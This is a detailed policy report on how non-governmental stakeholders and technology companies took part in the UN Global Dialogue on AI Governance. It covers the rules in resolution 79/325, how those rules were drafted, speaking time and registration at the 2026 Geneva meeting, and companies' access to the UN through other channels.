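# Civil society, industry and academic participation in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

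## What do the Dialogue's rules promise to participants who are not governments?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly United Nations meeting at which governments, companies, civil society groups and researchers discuss policy on artificial intelligence. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and meets next in New York on 3–4 May 2027. It cannot make binding decisions and does not cover military uses of AI.

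A UN advisory body on AI recommended a forum of this kind in 2024. In September of that year, the member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. Paragraph 56 of the Compact, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, commits them to start a dialogue "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". In UN usage, a stakeholder is any participant other than a government or an intergovernmental body: companies, civil society, academia and the technical community.

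The Compact left the working rules to a later negotiation among states. In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly asked ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain to co-facilitate the talks, according to Spain's foreign ministry in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The talks produced resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

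The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs to run each Dialogue, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia served in 2026. The Co-Chairs for 2027 are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. The UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue lists four bodies in the joint secretariat that supports the Co-Chairs: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the Secretary-General's own office.

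### How groups outside government usually get into UN meetings

Much of the argument over the Dialogue concerns the terms "intergovernmental" and "multistakeholder". In an intergovernmental forum, states make the decisions and others are present only as far as states allow. In a multistakeholder forum, governments and other stakeholders take part together, though nobody has settled how equal their roles must be.

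The standing route into UN meetings for non-governmental organizations (NGOs) is consultative status with the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). UN staff screen each application, a committee of 19 states questions the applicant and makes a recommendation, and the Council makes the final decision. Consultative status gives an NGO access to UN premises, the chance to speak at various meetings and the right to organize events. Over 6,400 NGOs had this status in September 2025, according to Inter Press Service's *NGOs on a Virtual Blacklist at UN High-Level Meetings of World Leaders* (2025), but the UN still restricts their access when world leaders are in the building, mainly on security grounds.

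Getting the status can take years, because questions from committee members push an application back to the next session. At its resumed session in 2026, the committee approved 71 of 102 new applications but only 19 of the 361 it had previously deferred, according to *UN NGO Committee resumed session* by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an NGO that follows the committee.

Organizations without consultative status, including companies and universities, can apply for special accreditation to a single event. UN-Habitat's *Recent cases on stakeholder engagement in United Nations Conferences* (2024) describes the steps for the Summit of the Future, the 2024 meeting that produced the Compact. A UN liaison office processed the applications and compiled a list, which the President of the General Assembly sent to member states. They had five days to object. Under this "non-objection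 basis," an organization is admitted unless a state objects. The President left the disputed organizations off the final list, but the Assembly had reserved the final decision for itself and restored them through an amendment from a member state.

States disagree over that last word. In May 2025 Russia tried to remove it from the rules for a meeting on youth, arguing that groups without ECOSOC vetting should not be able to take part over a state's objection. The United Kingdom's delegate answered that some governments object without giving reasons and that this "effectively amounts to a veto". The Assembly rejected the Russian amendment by 76 votes to 15, and 47 states abstained, according to the UN's *Member States Diverge over Civil Society Participation*.

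### What resolution 79/325 grants and what it leaves open

Three months after that vote the Assembly settled the rules for the Dialogue, and it left accreditation out of them. The provisions that matter to stakeholders in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the full text of resolution 79/325, are few:

- Paragraph 4 establishes the Dialogue in the Compact's words, "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", and lists seven subjects for it, among them safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights and open-source software.
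- Paragraph 5 sets the format. The Dialogue lasts up to two days and consists of "a multi-stakeholder plenary meeting with a high-level governmental segment", a presentation by the Scientific Panel (40 experts who report to the Dialogue each year) and thematic discussions.
- Paragraph 11 encourages governments, companies and foundations to support the Dialogue, for instance by paying for people from developing countries to travel, through contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency".

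Paragraph 11 creates no budget, so whether a researcher from a poor country can attend depends on whether someone volunteers to pay. The UN listed four contributors for 2026: the ASEAN Foundation, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the Heinrich Böll Foundation and the Slovak foreign ministry.

The resolution allows an NGO to take part if it is "relevant", but does not specify who judges relevance. It also contains no rules on who may speak, in what order or for how long, or on what the organizers must do with written input.

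The Dialogue's rules do not cover admission, which both helps and hurts organizations. The Summit of the Future's rules gave every state a formal chance to object to a named organization, while resolution 79/325 gives governments no such power. But under the Summit's rules, a rejected organization was named on a list and its case went to a vote in the Assembly, and the Dialogue's rules offer no equivalent. Whoever runs registration decides who is admitted, and can decide differently each year. *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society by the digital rights organization Global Partners Digital, rates the Dialogue "partly open" and warns groups not to assume that a place at one session guarantees a place at the next.

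The organizers have since promised more than the resolution requires. The UN's FAQ describes inclusion as a genuine opportunity to contribute and "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". It is fair to hold the organizers to that standard, but no state agreed to it and no procedure enforces it.

### How the participation language changed during 2025

States wrote the rules, and stakeholders had little opportunity to comment on them. The UN's official timetable, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, lists twelve sessions with governments between January and June 2025 and two with stakeholders, on 18 February and 2 April. Stakeholders could also send written comments for three weeks in February. Both stakeholder sessions and the comment period came before the first revised draft.

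The hardest question was whether to separate governments from other participants. At the consultation of 19 February, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, proposed two tracks. In one, governments would discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standard-setting. In the other, academia, industry and civil society would hold what the Group of 77 (2025) called "technical and ethical discussions". The co-facilitators adopted the tracks in the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) but described them as "connected". On 14 March the Group of 77 (2025) rejected that description. The bloc argued that governments should lead on policy while the others supply technical and ethical insight, and that any links between the tracks were "yet to be discussed".

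The bloc seems to be motivated more by concern for developing countries' influence than by hostility to NGOs. In the same March statement, it asked for measures to help these countries take part, and it opposed moving a yearly Dialogue from city to city because that would make it harder for them to attend. An intergovernmental track suits this aim because every state has a seat, while a stakeholder meeting favours those who can afford to travel.

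The zero draft of 19 March had no tracks, but it called the Dialogue "an intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform". The International Chamber of Commerce, or ICC (2025), warned that this phrase suggested two separate discussions and asked for the Compact's wording instead. Seven digital rights organizations and three academics made much the same objection in a joint letter, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). They said the draft gave civil society no structured role, only "ambiguous references to 'relevant stakeholders'". They also objected to the plan for a first meeting in New York that September, citing the risks to civil society participants from the Global Majority (their term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West), and asked for Geneva instead.

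The first revision, of 15 May, was the best draft for stakeholders. It returned to the Compact's phrase. It also made the thematic discussions multistakeholder and had the Co-Chairs write their summary in consultation with states and stakeholders, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups.

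The second revision, which the co-facilitators issued on 4 June, removed much of that. In the text that the UN published, the Co-Chairs draft the summary and do not have to consult anyone. The revision also dropped their duty, included in both earlier versions, to pass participants' suggestions on to the Scientific Panel. It lacked the zero draft's sentence that the Dialogue "shall be open to" relevant stakeholders, which is a firmer promise than "involving" them. The word "multi-stakeholder" moved from the thematic discussions to the plenary. The final resolution keeps the June wording on all four points.

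Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published two weeks later, called the second revision "a clear regression" that cut stakeholder engagement to "a single plenary segment". This is harsher than the text warrants. The draft no longer guaranteed stakeholders a role in the thematic discussions, but it did not exclude them, and in Geneva a stakeholder co-chaired each discussion.

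The same article reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support even this draft, and that their position centred on "the primacy of member states" and left little room for anyone else. The bloc's own statements are somewhat milder, giving stakeholders a separate track but reserving policy for governments. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus and recalled that it had wanted "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and "a strong intergovernmental framework".

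The European Union, by contrast, wanted a multistakeholder Dialogue. The UN reported that Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU at the adoption, said the bloc had consistently made the Dialogue's multistakeholder nature a priority. In April 2026 the EU (2026) was still asking the Co-Chairs for "a genuine multistakeholder platform" and complained that their plan gave more than one of the two days to plenary sessions. The EU had to ask because the resolution does not specify how the time should be divided.

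### What the Co-Chairs control

Under paragraph 7, the Co-Chairs "identify the main topics" of their Dialogue and draft its summary. They work within the seven subjects of paragraph 4, but these are broad and leave them much choice. The 2026 Co-Chairs regrouped the seven into four thematic clusters. The Co-Chairs' Summary is the meeting's only formal output. States do not negotiate it, and neither states nor stakeholders have a right to amend it.

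Governments have less at stake because they have no text to defend, so their delegates can speak more freely. The UN calls this "a deliberate design" that lets every country take part on an equal footing. But under this arrangement nobody has committed to anything. The outcome is a summary by two ambassadors, not the policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks that the Group of 77 had asked for.

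Stakeholders had their own reasons to oppose negotiation. When states negotiate a UN text, everyone else has to lobby them from outside the room. ICC wanted the Dialogue to exchange experience without "becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text", and the signatories of the joint letter feared that states would use the Dialogue to regulate AI among themselves. In an unnegotiated summary, a point from an NGO or a company can appear without any government's consent. But the Co-Chairs can just as easily leave it out, and there is no one to appeal to if they do. Global Partners Digital adds that the lack of negotiation reduces the summary's political weight.

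Paragraph 8 still provides for negotiation after the meetings. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue are to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The agreed text will go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

This paragraph of the draft resolution changed more than any other in the last weeks. The third revision, of 24 June, provided for consultations on a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). Under the fourth, which the UN published on 17 July, states would negotiate a declaration "open to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders". Governments had until the next day to object to that draft, according to Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025). At least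 one presumably did, because the papers with the UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025) include a fifth revision, dated 1 August.

The final version reduces the declaration to "common understandings" and drops the offer of endorsement. Instead, it requires the Co-Chairs to take into account "contributions from other stakeholders" as well as the summaries. This is probably better for stakeholders, because they can contribute before states agree on a text, whereas endorsement would have let them sign only a finished one. However, only states can agree on the text, and Williams and Cha will decide how to collect contributions and how much weight to give them.

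### Whether the mandate runs beyond 2027

Commentators disagree on whether the Assembly created a permanent yearly meeting or only the two in 2026 and 2027. The text supports a permanent meeting. In paragraph 5 the Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue "annually", alternating between Geneva and New York, and gave no end date. Paragraph 6 names the events beside which the Dialogue "will initially be held" in 2026 and 2027, but does not limit the number of meetings.

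The drafts also suggest that the Dialogue is meant to continue beyond its first two meetings. The second revision set the locations of the 2026 and 2027 meetings without the word "initially". The third, from the UN (2025), added that word and the alternation between the two cities, and neither addition would make much sense if the series ended after two meetings.

The Dialogue is annual and open-ended, though states will have an early chance to change or end it at the high-level review. The confusion about this probably comes from paragraph 12, under which the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the "continuation of the terms of reference" at that review. This could be read to mean that the mandate lapses without a new decision, but "may" does not require the Assembly to decide, and paragraph 5 still stands if it does nothing.

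The review falls in the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, a few months after the New York meeting. In the Compact, states promised that the review would have "the input and meaningful participation of all stakeholders". The Assembly, where only states vote, decides the Dialogue's future and any firmer rules for who takes part in it.

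## Who could attend the Geneva meeting, and who could speak?

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue at a three-hour meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, where the UN first had to divide speaking time between governments and stakeholders. Organizations outside government had to register by 17 September and indicate whether they wanted to speak. The UN chose speakers from those that asked to speak and placed their statements at regular intervals between those of governments, according to the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025). Each speaker had three minutes, or five on behalf of a group of states, before the microphone switched off automatically.

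The organizers set aside about two hours for these statements, enough for roughly 40 speakers at three minutes each. The UN has 193 member states, so an NGO or company that spoke took a place that a government might have wanted. The rules set no quota for stakeholders and no criteria for choosing among them.

### Registration for Geneva

On 20 May 2026, López and Tammsaar wrote on behalf of the United Nations (2026) to invite "all relevant stakeholders" to register for the Geneva meeting by 25 June. The UN registration page had four categories: Government, Private Sector, Academia and Others. Civil society had no category of its own and presumably came under Others. Applicants from NGOs, universities and companies had to upload an identity document and an official letter of nomination from the organization's head or the department concerned.

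Nobody could attend in a personal capacity, as CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026) notes. This excluded independent researchers and probably many informal community groups. They could still watch online, and the UN accepted written submissions from individuals.

The registration page did not require consultative status with ECOSOC, which can take years to obtain. This made registration easier for a small NGO, which could submit a letter from its director instead. However, the organizers kept the right to review and confirm every registration, and the page listed no criteria for that review.

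Neither the invitation nor the registration page gave states a way to object to an applicant, though a government could still have complained to the organizers in private. There is no public record of a refusal. After the meeting, five civil society coalitions published a detailed list of procedural complaints, none of which was about a refused registration. That suggests refusals were rare or absent, but the evidence is weak because an organization the UN turned away might not have told anyone.

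According to the UN, over 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of more than 1,000 stakeholder entities. The Co-Chairs' Summary has the same totals, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

Earlier figures differ. On the first afternoon, ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, said she thought 170 countries had collected their badges, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*. On 8 July, Tammsaar spoke of over 100 countries, 1,800 entities and 2,200 participants, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). That is little more than one participant per entity, even if none of them were government delegates, so the 1,800 may include organizations that registered but did not come. The UN's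 current figures are probably the best available, but they do not separate companies from NGOs and universities, so the size of each group is unclear.

### What 32 organizations asked for

On 16 April, before registration opened, 32 organizations wrote to the Co-Chairs about how the meeting should work. Most were digital rights groups, many of them from the Global Majority. Their letter is available as Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It responded to the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* (2026), a draft programme under which stakeholders could "follow" the government plenaries but not speak in them. The signatories argued that they were only asking states to keep commitments in earlier UN texts, not making new demands.

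Their most measurable request was that non-governmental stakeholders get at least 50% of session time to talk with each other and with governments. The table compares the April draft with the final timetable in the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

| Part of the programme | April draft | July timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Government plenaries | 2 h 30 min | 3 h 30 min |
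| Multistakeholder plenaries | 4 h | 2 h 30 min |
| Each of the four cluster discussions | 2 h | 3 h |

Both versions also had a 90-minute panel on existing governance initiatives, which the table leaves out.

After the letter, the organizers gave governments an extra hour of plenary time and cut the multistakeholder plenaries by an hour and a half. They also lengthened the four cluster discussions. This probably mattered more to an ordinary NGO, because anyone on the speakers' list could speak in them, while the multistakeholder plenaries consisted mostly of invited speakers. But the clusters ran two at a time, so an organization with one representative in Geneva could follow at most two in person.

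Even the longer government plenaries were too short. On the second afternoon the chair was still calling government speakers from the previous day's list, and Tammsaar later acknowledged criticism that the Dialogue had not accommodated every state. Giving stakeholders half of the two days would have meant turning away more governments or shortening their statements, and the signatories did not say which they preferred.

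### A count of speakers in one cluster

The clusters came closest to meeting the request. In Cluster 3, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, the facilitator announced that governments and other participants would alternate. The transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* allows a rough check of whether they did, though speech-recognition software produced it and garbled some names.

About 21 speakers from the list took the floor: ten governments, nine stakeholders and two UN bodies. Stakeholders made up about 43% of these speakers, or 47% excluding the UN bodies. Both UN bodies spoke in turns between governments, so the organizers seem to have counted them as "other participants".

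This near-parity is partly due to absences. About nine listed speakers did not come forward when called, and six of those were governments. If everyone had spoken, the stakeholders' share would have been closer to 40%. The invited panels were less balanced. Of the ten panellists, three came from companies or NGOs and four from governments or the European Union. The other three were the head of a UN agency and two members of the Scientific Panel.

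"Stakeholder" is also a broad label. The nine included the consulting firm EY, a Dubai cable company, an international standards body and a group representing cities. Only WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses, is a human rights organization. The 50% request applied to companies and NGOs alike, so a session could meet it with hardly any civil society speakers.

The signatories had also asked for a format in which governments and stakeholders could respond to each other in real time, but Cluster 3 offered little of this. Speakers delivered timed, prepared statements from a lectern, and the Universal Postal Union representative's microphone was cut off mid-sentence. Governments and NGOs did not respond to each other's statements. The panels had moderators, but the first moderator enforced a three-minute limit so strictly that she apologized to the panellists for cutting them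 off.

The main exception was an exercise in which participants spent four minutes discussing their top priority with a stranger. At the end they could hand in the result on a Post-it note.

### Who received the prominent places

Inscription, or signing up in advance for the list of speakers, opened on 8 June. States signed up through the UN's system and stakeholders through an online form. Signing up did not guarantee a speaking slot. In Cluster 3, the facilitator called forward only those who had also received a message confirming that they would speak.

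The Co-Chairs chose the people who would lead the clusters. They received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organizations, according to a letter of 8 June from the United Nations (2026). The joint secretariat made an initial analysis, and the Co-Chairs then weighed expertise, region, gender and type of organization. They paired a minister with a stakeholder in each cluster:

- **Cluster 1, opportunities and implications:** Gabon and Rashid Khan of the company Yellow.ai
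- **Cluster 2, AI divides:** Trinidad and Tobago and Jovan Kurbalija of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats
- **Cluster 3, safe, secure and trustworthy AI:** Costa Rica and Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI, a non-profit
- **Cluster 4, human rights:** Spain and Linda Bonyo of Lawyers Hub Africa

These cluster co-chairs opened the sessions, helped finalize the programmes and reported the main points. Pairing stakeholders with ministers gave them equal standing in the room, which the resolution had not required. The role still differed from the civil society liaison that the 32 organizations wanted, who would have helped the Co-Chairs involve stakeholders before, during and after the meeting, and perhaps helped with the Summary. Each cluster co-chair had one subject and about four weeks to prepare. None of the four stakeholders came from an organization that had signed the letter.

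Some signatories did speak from the stage. The Internet Society lists representatives of Derechos Digitales and Women at the Table on the Cluster 1 panels. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of 73 member organizations, gave the keynote in the closing multistakeholder plenary. APC's title for the speech places it in the "high-level governmental segment", but the session of government statements had already ended.

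In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Raman Jit Singh Chima, APC's global programme director, told delegates he felt "a bit uneasy" about discussing AI governance as if it had no history. In his view, international cooperation on the internet had worked when governments, companies, researchers and civil society worked together. He also said, according to the full transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, that people without internet access can have their data collected for AI models but have no way to comment on how AI is governed. He urged the UN to remember this experience when planning the New York meeting.

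Two of the four panellists who followed him also came from outside governments and the UN: Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. However, the timetable for the first day's multistakeholder plenary lists six speakers, including a Nigerian minister, the head of the UN University and the head of a US business association, but nobody from the 32 signatory organizations.

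### Documents, travel and visas

The signatories wanted background documents and guiding questions at least seven working days in advance. On 8 June the Co-Chairs promised the detailed programme and concept notes "in due course". It is unclear when participants received all of these. The Scientific Panel launched its preliminary report, the meeting's main scientific document, on Wednesday 1 July. The Dialogue opened the following Monday, so the report came out later than the signatories had asked.

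The organizers did part of what the letter requested on travel. The joint secretariat and the Digital Cooperation Fund ran a global call and selected participants from developing countries. The four outside contributors supported these participants with money or in kind. The UN does not say how many people benefited.

Money did not solve the visa problem. Geetha Raju of the Center for Responsible AI, at the Indian Institute of Technology, was due to speak in Cluster 3 but could not get a visa at short notice. A colleague read her statement and said the case showed how hard it is for people from poorer countries to reach such forums. Finlay thanked him for "that important last message" and brought up visas again in her closing summary. Registration closed only eleven days before the meeting, so anyone who registered late and needed a visa had very little time to get one.

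The last major request was that the organizers publish an account of how they used outside input, including where contributors disagreed. The UN put the 1,532 written submissions it received online, so readers can see who asked for what. In its FAQ, the UN says the submissions "informed" the agenda but does not trace any decision to a particular contribution.

### The complaints afterwards and the Co-Chairs' replies

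On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue, López and Tammsaar took questions at a meeting in Geneva under an initiative called Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI). The hosts were the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, NGOs, academics and investors, and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, one of the April signatories. On 31 July, five coalitions, including MAP-AI, published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the Co-Chairs' "careful stewardship" and listed the changes they wanted. The letter, the meeting and the joint assessment are not independent judgments of the Dialogue, because the groups behind them overlap.

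The coalitions wrote that women and Indigenous Peoples, among others, had too little representation. On 8 July, López had already acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, and attributed their absence partly to language barriers. She thought the regional consultations had worked better for this reason, and urged stakeholders to organize deliberately to bring these groups in next time.

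It was a frank admission from someone who had run the meeting, but her remedy leaves much of the work to organizations with little money. The Co-Chairs and the secretariat had more control over the programme and over who was selected for travel support. The coalitions also asked the organizers to reserve plenary roles for civil society from developing countries and to pay special attention to groups such as Indigenous Peoples, workers and young people.

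The coalitions also found that opportunities for direct engagement between governments and other stakeholders "remained limited". Tammsaar had been more favourable on 8 July, calling the creation of a UN platform for meaningful exchange the Dialogue's core achievement. He did hope that the second Dialogue would be "more substantial" and aim at practical results. The Cluster 3 transcript supports the coalitions' view. Governments and NGOs heard each other's positions, which has some value, but did not discuss them.

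At the MAP-AI meeting, participants asked how the organizers selected contributors and used their input. Several civil society organizations said they had had no chance to engage, and described some of the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". The Global Network Initiative reported these comments without naming the organizations, so it is impossible to tell how widespread the experience was. The Co-Chairs had spoken before the group discussions and did not answer this criticism directly. Tammsaar had said only that the last of the Dialogue's three phases, the Summary and its follow-up, was still to come.

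The coalitions asked the secretariat for logistical support with visas, especially for people from the Global South. Tammsaar had pointed to efforts to pay the travel costs of those who could not afford them, but these would not have helped Raju.

Other recommendations suggest that the organizers had left some participants uncertain until late. The coalitions asked for explicit confirmation for everyone on the speakers' list, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a clearer explanation of what the cluster co-chairs do. They also asked for a way to take input from people who could not attend, or who attended but could not speak. The published account of the Co-Chairs' remarks on 8 July includes no reply to these points. The problems would take little effort to fix, and the decision is now largely up to Williams and Cha, the Co-Chairs for 2027.

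### Access to the New York meeting

The President of the General Assembly appointed Williams and Cha on 16 October 2026, a little over six months before the meeting, which will take place alongside a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals. The UN has not published the registration rules, and the home page of the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* offers only a sign-up for updates. Contributions for travel support remain open, but there is no new call for applicants yet.

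The UN has also not announced any help with visas. Participants from abroad will need permission to enter the United States. In April, the digital rights groups asked the organizers to consider visas and immigration policy when choosing a venue.

Access to the building could also be tighter if the 2027 meeting is at UN headquarters. The Geneva meeting took place in a commercial exhibition centre. The closest precedent for a meeting at headquarters is the September 2025 launch, for which stakeholders had to wait for a confirmation email and then collect a special ticket.

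## On what terms did technology companies take part?

Companies registered for Geneva on much the same terms as universities and NGOs, and no rule required them to attend. The United Nations' *Featured Attendees (2026)* names more than 100 ministers, officials, executives and researchers, but Microsoft and Google are the only leading AI developers with company representatives on it. Microsoft sent its president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton. Google sent Yossi Matias, who runs Google Research. Other companies on the list include the Indian IT company Infosys, the Korean telecoms company KT, the image library Shutterstock and the start-ups Amini, Qhala and Credal. The list also includes two Scientific Panel members who work for AI developers, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, but Panel members serve in a personal capacity.

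The list has nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. They may still have attended, because the list also omits Rashid Khan of Yellow.ai, who co-chaired a cluster. On the second day, Jaan Tallinn quoted a remark that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had made "yesterday", but didn't say where Clark had made it. Nobody from the five companies gave a keynote in the closing plenary or sat on the panel in either multistakeholder plenary.

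Governments sometimes spoke about developers instead. China's minister praised DeepSeek's open models and France's mentioned Mistral AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. A Russian deputy minister promoted GigaChat and YandexGPT. Estonia's president, Alar Karis, told Cluster 1 that his country was too small to build its own AI platform for schools, so OpenAI and Google had made one for it. These governments promote the companies or are their customers, so they are probably less likely than others to ask them hard questions.

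### What companies said and promised

On the first morning UN Secretary-General António Guterres made two sets of demands of AI companies. The first was a child safety pledge with three rules:

- Companies should not release a system that children can reach without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight.
- They should not let their AI generate sexual images of children, and should detect, report and remove such images.
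- Their systems should connect a child in distress to human support.

Second, Guterres wanted every major AI company to disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of its systems, and to run all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030.

In his keynote the next afternoon, Smith addressed neither and spoke mainly about unequal use of AI. According to Microsoft, 27% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15% in the Global South, and on current trends the northern rate will be more than double the southern rate within a year. He called for electricity, internet access, digital skills and models that work in more languages. He conceded that over the past year "AI has raced forward and AI governance has not kept pace", and named cybersecurity as a present risk and biology as a future one.

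He proposed that governments, companies and NGOs cooperate, and that countries adopt rules that work together. He said Microsoft was trying to invest in infrastructure, but the transcript contains no amount or date, and no rule that the company would accept. Microsoft would also gain business if poorer countries used more AI. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it may help explain why he spent more time on adoption than on obligations.

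Syed Ahmed of Infosys made a narrower and more useful contribution in Cluster 3. Infosys has to comply with overlapping rules in many countries, so it tried to build an AI model that would match the requirements of one framework to those of another. This was harder than the company expected. Ahmed said, for example, that transparency under an ISO standard means a model must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means the company must supply evidence such as system logs. He asked for a shared map of the individual controls each framework requires, because a shared vocabulary would not be enough.

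Current AI, a non-profit with government, philanthropic and private-sector partners, made the most concrete announcement in the closing plenary. Its chief executive said it would launch an early version of a chatbot made entirely from open-source components that Thursday.

### The Partnerships Hub

In May 2026 the UN opened the AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub, a voluntary online showcase for pledges and projects connected to the four clusters. Member states, UN bodies and stakeholders could submit entries until 23 June, and the Hub presented more than 350.

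According to the UN, that number covers "commitments, announcements and initiatives" from every group, not just companies. A new promise to spend money and a description of an existing training course can each count as one entry.

The organizers reviewed submissions against eligibility criteria and featured a selection. Checks on whether contributors deliver look much weaker. The United Nations in Cambodia wrote in a call for entries that contributors "can continue to update their entries with implementation progress through 2027". Contributors therefore report their own progress and seem free not to report at all. Neither the call nor the UN's FAQ mentions an independent check. Self-reporting is reasonable for a noticeboard that helps organizations find partners, but it makes an entry on the Hub weak evidence that a company has done anything.

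### The AI for Good Global Commission

Several of the executives missing from the Dialogue's list sit on a commission elsewhere in the UN system, the AI for Good Global Commission. Rwanda's president Paul Kagame, Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff and ITU's Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin launched it on 2 July, four days before the Dialogue opened. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Brookings Institution, puts its membership at about 44. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its own donors. The commission's members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, James Manyika of Google, Clark of Anthropic and Smith of Microsoft, alongside several heads of state. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) describes it as an attempt to connect the executives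 building advanced AI with politicians.

The Commission is an ITU body, separate from the Dialogue. Resolution 79/325 did not create it, and it has no say over the Co-Chairs' Summary. But the two are linked in several ways. ITU is part of the Dialogue's joint secretariat, which it coordinated with UNESCO in 2026, and Bogdan-Martin is the Commission's vice-chair. The Commission first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, during ITU's own summit at the same exhibition centre. Two of the three keynote speakers in the Dialogue's closing plenary, Smith and Iceland's president Halla Tómasdóttir, are also commissioners. There is no sign that a role in one led to a role in the other, and the organizers may simply have invited prominent people who were already coming to Geneva.

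The Commission plans to meet every year and issue non-binding "calls to action". According to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission*, one of its three focus areas is trust, where it will examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI development. Executives on the Commission will therefore help advise on how much intervention their own companies should face.

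The Commission gives some companies a channel that most other stakeholders lack. It says it includes civil society, but a launch text carried by IT-Online describes the founding members as heads of state and government, company executives and heads of UN agencies. An executive on the Commission can expect to meet presidents each year, whereas an NGO at the Dialogue has to apply again for a speaking slot of a few minutes. The third keynote speaker, Raman Jit Singh Chima of APC, may have had this in mind when he urged UN agencies to learn from internet governance "as they design commissions and other fora".

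Companies also have access to political leaders outside the UN. In June, France invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies. Together, the lunch and the Commission include all five companies missing from the Dialogue's list. These companies can reach heads of government without the Dialogue, so they have less reason to attend two days of timed statements.

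### The United States took part at working level

The United States, the government with the most influence over these companies, also kept a low profile. Six heads of state and government and more than 60 ministers came to Geneva, but the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation "at the working level". Costa Rica's minister told Cluster 3 that American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

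Strickland said that industry must be "a core partner in AI security" because, unlike government, it knows the state of AI development. In her view, only voluntary cooperation can adapt quickly enough to new challenges without stifling innovation. This matches domestic policy, as a presidential order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing and sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to some models before release.

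The EU and other governments can still regulate what American companies sell in their markets. But the Dialogue cannot bind anyone, and given the US position, American developers have little reason to expect the Geneva talks to lead to obligations at home.

### The case for company participation and the case against leaving it unstructured

Few people in Geneva argued for keeping companies out. Companies hold information that governments need, and they would have to carry out any rules that states agree. Ahmed's account of trying to match different transparency requirements shows the practical value of including them, since a diplomat who has never had to comply with both frameworks could easily miss the problem. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* examines the disadvantages for both states and firms when public authority and private capability are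 disconnected.

Strickland and Tallinn agreed that developers know far more than governments about what their systems can do and how safe they are. Strickland concluded that cooperation should be voluntary. Tallinn wanted international pressure to keep development at a safe pace, and pointed out that leaders of top AI companies say they would like to slow down but cannot because of commercial and geopolitical pressure. If he is right about the competition, voluntary cooperation will tend to fail when it would make a company lose its lead. It can still work for measures that threaten that lead less, such as sharing information about security flaws.

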